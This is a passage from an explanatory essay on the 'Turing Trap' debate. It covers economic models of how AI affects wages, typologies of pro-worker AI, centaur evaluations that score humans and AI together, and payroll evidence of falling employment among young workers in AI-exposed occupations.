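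Ide and Talamàs prove that this pattern holds generally when people and machines work together. Workers' income falls when AI improves at things people still do better, and rises when AI improves at things it already does better than people. If AI starts out worse than people at everything and improves gradually, workers' income must fall before it can recover, which creates the valley. Unless people are weak in every respect, the best AI for workers is as good as possible where they are weak and as bad as possible where they are strong. This is close to Brynjolfsson's advice to work on problems that are hard for humans and easy for machines.

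However, the basic model gives everyone the same abilities, so it can't show a transfer from taxi drivers to newcomers. With two kinds of worker, Ide and Talamàs prove that income falls where AI is worse than both and rises where it is better than both. Their result doesn't cover the case that interests the Toronto economists, where a navigation app is better than newcomers but not better than trained drivers.

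The model also has no trap when AI never fails. A doctor with the abilities above would then earn 0.65, more than twice what she makes alone. She stays useful because there are always more patients, and each one she treats by herself saves some of the AI's time. Workers do worse if machines are scarce, since the machines' owners then take part of the value of working together. Ide and Talamàs find that wages can drop suddenly when demand for machines outgrows the supply.

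### Why only new tasks help workers without hurting others

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) replace the two categories of automation and augmentation with five. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do.

| Type of technology | What it does | Example | Effect on the value of expertise |
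| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour-augmenting | Makes workers better at tasks they already do | Electric cable stripper | Could go either way |
| Capital-augmenting | Makes machines better at tasks they already do | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Could go either way |
| Automating | Takes over workers' tasks | Robot that installs cables | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling | Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | Blood oximeter | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts |
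| New-task-creating | Creates work that needs new expertise | Fibre-optic networks | Rises |

Only the last type is unambiguously pro-worker. An electrician with a better tool installs more cable per hour, but the price of installation also falls, and if it falls faster than her output rises, she earns less. An oximeter lets a medical technician check a patient's blood oxygen without a blood test, which makes the technician more useful but reduces the need for the people who handled those tests. Fibre-optic networks needed installers with knowledge that hardly anyone had, so the new installers didn't take work from anyone.

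Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the difference with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics, who earned a median of $79,000 in the United States in 2024. With the first, "any kid with a screwdriver" can maintain a plane by following instructions, so airlines stop paying for training. The second helps qualified mechanics diagnose harder faults but also lets beginners compete with veterans. The third trains mechanics to service spacecraft, work that is in growing demand and that almost nobody does yet.

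The finding that new work pays well is partly true by definition, because only work that requires scarce expertise counts as new. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, and the pay was low because the skills were common or easy to learn. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this closer to "more work" than to new work. New work also may not go to the people who need it. After 1980, automation displaced many factory and clerical workers, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often required a degree.

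The scheme still poses a problem for Brynjolfsson, because his category of augmentation includes changes that affect workers differently. His bulldozer is labour-augmenting, a type of technology that can lower wages as well as raise them. His definition also covers both a nurse who takes over a doctor's task and a mechanic who learns to repair rockets, though only the nurse competes with someone already doing the job.

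This is just as much a problem for the Toronto economists, because what they call a Turing Transformation is the same thing as expertise-levelling. Acemoglu and colleagues agree with them that ride-hailing gave millions of people work and reduced existing drivers' pay, but decline to call it pro-worker. They add that self-driving taxis may now displace the new drivers too. Opening a job to more people helps them only while the common task still requires a person, and Korinek's argument about the last step leads to the same conclusion.

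### Can anyone tell in advance?

Gans was not persuaded by the five types, and writes in a reply on his newsletter that he still doesn't know what pro-worker AI is. He argues that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads a capability to more workers will tend to make that capability worth less. The definition requires both more capability and more value. Both can increase when demand for a skill grows faster than the number of people who have it, as with the spacecraft mechanics, but nobody can be sure beforehand that demand will grow that fast.

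His example of education is harder to answer. Teaching everyone to read levelled expertise and ended the advantage of the few who already could, yet nobody calls universal schooling anti-worker. Acemoglu and colleagues could reply that they call levelling technologies mixed, not bad. Schooling also differs from software in who holds the knowledge, which matters for Brynjolfsson's argument about ownership. A nurse who learns to diagnose keeps that knowledge when she changes jobs, but if she only passes on an AI's diagnosis, the knowledge belongs to whoever owns the AI, and she can do the task only while she has access to the AI.

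Acemoglu has also used the term "pro-worker" more loosely than the paper does. In July 2026 he told the economist Tyler Cowen, in Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*, that it means AI that lets workers, such as nurses and electricians, do "new or more sophisticated things". But if AI helps a nurse do things that doctors already do, it is expertise-levelling, which is not unambiguously pro-worker under the paper's definition. Gans's complaint about the definition therefore has some merit. Acemoglu told Cowen that he doesn't want a regulator to decide which AI qualifies, and would start by changing what technology companies aspire to.

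Gans thinks economists should identify a market failure, as they did with pollution, before promoting one kind of technology over another. Acemoglu and colleagues name several, including misaligned incentives and an ideology that favours automation. In the Brookings version of their paper, they say these failures lead to systematic underinvestment in pro-worker AI. In the National Bureau of Economic Research version, they say only that the failures "may lead to" it, which is easier to defend.

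The two men argued again in October 2026, when Acemoglu posted a series of questions about AI on Twitter and Gans answered them. Gans (2026) collected the posts in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*. The subject this time was AI that acts in unintended ways, not wages, but they again disagreed about how much to decide in advance. Acemoglu wants democratic institutions to choose AI's direction and, as Gans describes his position, would confine it to safe domains. Gans objects that this would leave experiments to a few organisations, and prefers to deal with problems as they appear. That approach would also suit labour policy if nobody can predict which jobs a technology will create, but it works only while the people harmed can still get the problem fixed, which they can't do in a Turing Trap.

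### Unlike people and in need of people

Much of the confusion comes from conflating whether an AI system resembles humans in what it does with whether its work requires a human. Brynjolfsson often writes as if systems unlike humans will need them. For example, he describes working on problems that are hard for people and easy for machines as a way of "augmenting the workforce", but a machine that solves such a problem may not need human workers.

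Whether a technology copies a human skill does not determine whether it replaces people. A robot cashier does both. Translation software on eBay also copies a human skill, but merchants still do the selling. An X-ray machine does something no human eye can, and hospitals still employ people to interpret the images. The AI agents that solved a Millennium Prize problem did something no mathematician had managed, but they worked in place of mathematicians rather than augmenting them.

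Brynjolfsson himself says that AGI in the literal sense would not be human-like, which raises the same difficulty. Such a system could still replace workers in every job that consists of solving problems, so his warning about human-like AI would not cover the most complete substitute for labour.

This affects Brynjolfsson's proposal, which Agrawal and colleagues quote, that researchers replace the Turing test with benchmarks for AI-powered systems that "exceed anything that could be done by humans alone". The mathematical agents would do very well on such a benchmark. To protect workers' bargaining power, the benchmark would also have to measure how much worse the system does when nobody is working with it.

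## How the essay was taken up, and what later evidence shows

Brynjolfsson has since helped design a benchmark that could measure this. In November 2022 he hoped to publish new benchmarks within about a year, but the design did not come out until 2025.

### Changing what researchers measure

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argue that benchmarks direct machine learning research and that most benchmarks leave people out. They want researchers to use *centaur evaluations* more, which score a person and an AI system solving a task together. The term comes from chess, where a team of a human and a computer is called a centaur.

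The project's web page, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, explains how to build one. The designers choose the participants and decide how much training to allow. They build an interface that controls what the person and the model can each see and do, and they set scoring rules, including limits on time and computing. The lab then describes the team as economists describe a firm, with a production function:

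Y = f(K, L)

Y is the team's performance, L is the minutes of human time, and K is the computing budget, measured in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. When K is zero, Y is the score of the person working alone, and when L is zero, it is the score of the AI working alone.

Suppose two models help a lawyer check contracts, and each test allows the same computing budget and 30 minutes of her time. The scores in this example are invented and run from 0 to 100.

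| | Lawyer alone, f(0, 30) | AI alone, f(K, 0) | Together, f(K, 30) | AI adds | Lawyer adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 50 | 80 | 82 | 32 | 2 |
| Model B | 50 | 60 | 78 | 28 | 18 |

An ordinary benchmark would rank model A first, and so would a ranking by joint score, even though the lawyer adds almost nothing to model A. Ranking models by what the lawyer adds would put model B first, but developers could then raise their models' rank by making them worse at working alone. The lab recommends reporting all of these numbers, along with how much the score rises for each extra minute of human time. That last number is the most relevant to wages because it measures what an employer gets for paying someone to work longer.

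Even a full set of numbers wouldn't change an employer's incentives. A law firm reading this table would see that model A scores higher without a lawyer (80) than model B does with one. Centaur evaluations would help workers if developers used them to raise model B's joint score well above what any model can score alone.

Such tests are still rare. The lab blames the cost, the difficulty of reproducing results with human subjects, and a tradition going back to Turing of judging machines by how human they seem. The lab is still preparing its own evaluations. *UpBench* (2025), a framework for testing AI agents on real labour-market tasks, cites the proposal.

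*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, August 2026) tested AI models on seven realistic work tasks. Each model did every task itself and, separately, wrote advice for a weaker model, which then did the task. A panel of AI judges compared the results in pairs without knowing which model was behind them, and the researchers ran everything ten times. The model that did the task best also gave the best advice on only two of the seven tasks. On three tasks, the weaker model did better with no advice than with advice from any of the others, and only one model's advice helped on average.

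This supports Haupt and Brynjolfsson's view that testing models on their own is a poor guide to how well they help. It is weaker evidence about helping people, because the worker was also a language model. A person can ask a follow-up question, ignore bad advice or know something about the client that the assistant doesn't. The assistants were also more capable than the worker they advised, so a business might well have used an assistant without the worker.

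*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, a position paper by Kulveit, Leech and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, makes a similar proposal and answers the practical objections. Tests with people are slow and expensive, so the paper proposes saving them for systems close to release. Developers would use ordinary benchmarks for basic screening and simulated users to try out designs, although simulated users probably underrepresent people's biases, moods and fatigue.

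People also differ in skill and motivation, which makes results noisy and hard to reproduce. Kulveit and colleagues reply that researchers already have methods to handle this, and suggest starting by measuring how good each participant is at working with AI. For a first experiment, they would give participants real problems from open-source software projects. Some participants would work alone, some with AI in real time, and some with AI at separate times. In a fourth condition, the AI would work alone.

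This design would show how much people add if the difference is large. Detecting a difference as small as the two points the lawyer adds to model A could take hundreds of participants, and developers might replace the model before researchers finished recruiting.

Measurement may also be the smaller part of the problem. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that AI designed to work with people needs different technology, which researchers neglect partly because of economic incentives and partly because of the culture of computer science. Unger works at Brynjolfsson's lab. Their proposals include "white box agents", which show their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps so that a person can intervene midway, and agents fast enough to hold a real conversation. To build white box agents, developers need step-by-step records of how professionals work. Programmers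 have left such records in public code repositories, but lawyers and doctors mostly haven't.

Those records could also defeat the purpose. Unger and Narayanan acknowledge that companies already collect them to automate jobs. Brynjolfsson's argument about ownership implies that the records could reduce those professionals' bargaining power.

### Who gains when AI helps

Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond wrote the best-known workplace study of AI assistance, *Generative AI at Work* (2025). They studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let them compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. The assistant suggested replies during each chat, and the agent decided whether to use them. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. The gain was about 30 percent for less skilled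 and less experienced agents. The most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

The support software counts as augmentation under Brynjolfsson's definition, because beginners could do things they couldn't do before and a person still handled every chat. It counts as automation under the Toronto economists' reasoning, because it had learned the best agents' habits and took over much of the skill of knowing what to say. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither is enough to predict whether the agents will keep their jobs. If the number of customer problems stays the same, a company that needed 100 agents now needs 87, but it may keep all 100 if cheaper support leads it to offer more.

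Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, add a third category to automation and augmentation: *simplification*, in which AI lowers the skill a task requires. They estimated a model of the labour market from decades of data on American workers' careers, and used language models to judge how AI might change each task. In their middle scenario, average wages rise by 28 percent and the ratio of 90th- to 10th-percentile wages falls by 24 percent. Simplification causes most of the fall in inequality. Automation and augmentation cause most of the rise in average wages, but neither changes the distribution of wages much.

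If Althoff and Reichardt are right, Brynjolfsson's two categories omit the change that most affects who gains. But their model can't be used to test his claim about bargaining power, because it assumes that competition always makes employers pay workers the full value of what they add. The average wage gain also shrinks from 28 percent to 0.3 percent when Althoff and Reichardt include the costs of adopting AI, which are highest for low-skilled workers.

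### Fewer jobs for beginners

Beginners can benefit from an AI assistant at work only if someone hires them. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to track employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI. In their August 2026 revision, they find that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

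This doesn't mean that 19 percent of the jobs disappeared. As Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) explain in *No Widespread Displacement*, their summary of the revision, young workers' employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations between November 2022 and June 2026, and grew by about 10 percent in the others:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Nearly half the gap therefore comes from growth elsewhere. Companies mostly hired fewer young people, and there was no comparable gap for experienced workers. Interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) found a similar pattern. People at 58 companies that use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, described few layoffs but reduced hiring.

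Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on Claude to group occupations by how people use AI. Employment of young workers fell mainly in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to the AI. Where people mostly work through tasks with it, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. Of the later evidence, this finding is closest to the essay's argument, and Brynjolfsson would have predicted it in 2022.

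The pattern is less clear in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the figures every month. Among young workers, employment is weaker in occupations with a higher share of automated use, but it has no clear relationship with the share of augmented use. In Anthropic's overall figures for its chat service, the two shares add up to nearly 100 percent, so a link with one should normally mean an opposite link with the other. Unless the unclassified remainder varies a lot between occupations, the contrast may be less robust than it looks.

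Anthropic's categories also differ from Brynjolfsson's. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automated if the user gives an instruction and little else, or only asks for changes such as a more casual tone. A senior programmer who gives Claude ten tasks in a morning is automating by this measure, though she may be worth more to her employer than before. Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 users, and those who delegated the most were the most optimistic about what AI would do for their pay and job security. The respondents are not a random sample of workers, but their answers are a reason not to treat delegation as a sign that someone is losing bargaining power.

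Another payroll finding fits Brynjolfsson's argument that know-how nobody has written down still belongs to the person who has it. Employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, found in textbooks and written procedures. It rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely more on what people learn through practice.

Software is a useful case because so much of its know-how is public. Unger and Narayanan believe that open code led to AI that amplifies programmers' abilities, and that programmers would have fared worse with AI that produced finished software nobody could read. On the dashboard, employment has grown among older developers but fallen sharply among those aged 22 to 25. The amplification seems to have helped experienced developers.

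### Whether AI is the cause

Critics have proposed other explanations, including interest rates, overhiring by technology companies, remote work and the after-effects of the pandemic. Interviewed by Lichtenberg (2026) for *‘It’s not going away’*, Brynjolfsson replied that the work most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, is among the least exposed to AI. The pattern remains when he leaves out the technology sector or accounts for remote work, and the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

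His own team's cautions are harder to dismiss. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their ADP sample than in national surveys. Part of it also appeared before generative AI was in wide use. With the broadest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and the lab thinks other causes probably explain the earlier part, which covers about two years of shrinking opportunities for young workers.

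*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) partly tests the role of education. Between the first halves of 2023 and 2026, employment of workers under 30 fell by about 9 percent in the quarter of occupations where exposure to AI increased most, and rose by 3 percent in the quarter where it increased least. In the first group, employment of young workers without a bachelor's degree fell by about 15 percent, and a weak market for graduates can't explain the gap among these workers.

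There is much less evidence that AI has affected total employment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that find no discernible link between the two. Brynjolfsson told the Washington Post in August 2026 that there was "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction", as quoted in Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely*. He expected AI to be enormously more capable by 2030, with unemployment still in its historical range. He also repeated his complaint from the essay that tax policy pushes managers to replace workers.

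Low unemployment doesn't rule out the Turing Trap, since people can have jobs and still have little bargaining power. But if companies in 2030 still need almost everyone who wants a job, workers as a group will still be able to threaten to stop working.

Radiology has so far developed as the essay's example suggested. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, US regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, yet the country has a shortage of radiologists, partly because its population is ageing.

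Brynjolfsson is more worried about the start of people's careers, because companies that don't hire beginners won't have experienced workers later. In a Fortune commentary, *The Turing Trap is turning into a Talent Trap*, Auguste and Heck (2026) extend this worry to people without degrees. They identify about 75 "gateway" occupations, such as customer service, that account for 62 percent of the job changes that lead to higher pay. By their count, 18.6 million people work in the gateway jobs most exposed to AI.

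Auguste and Heck describe the Turing Trap as the mistake of building AI to imitate people. The essay uses the term for the economic state that could result, which is much harder to correct than an engineering mistake. Brynjolfsson himself has sometimes stressed the more hopeful half of the argument, as when he told Fortune (2023) that the key to developing AI was "augmenting humans rather than mimicking them".

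### Shares of use and shares of income

In November 2025, 52 percent of conversations on Claude's chat service involved augmented use and 45 percent automated use, according to Anthropic's *Economic Research*. Anthropic (2026) found in its March report that the augmented share had risen slightly by February 2026.

These figures are weak evidence of whether the economy is avoiding the trap, because people have been moving coding work from the chat service to tools where they delegate more. In the June data, a typical blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Anthropic's chat products but a single prompt in Claude Code, its programming tool. When delegated work moves out of the chat service, the share of augmented work there rises even if nobody works more closely with AI.

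Labour's share of income is closer to the essay's subject. Employee pay and benefits make up roughly half of US gross domestic income. Their share peaked at well above half around 1970, so the decline began decades before generative AI.

A further fall in labour's share of gross income would be consistent with Brynjolfsson's prediction that owners would get most of the gains, but AI could cause one without replacing anyone. Gross income includes depreciation, which is the value equipment loses as it ages, and the chips in data centres lose value quickly. A boom in data centres can therefore lower labour's share even if every worker keeps the same job and pay. High profits at chipmakers can do the same. Pay falling behind in occupations where AI takes over people's tasks would be better evidence for the essay, but so far Brynjolfsson and colleagues find the change mainly in employment and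 much less in base pay.
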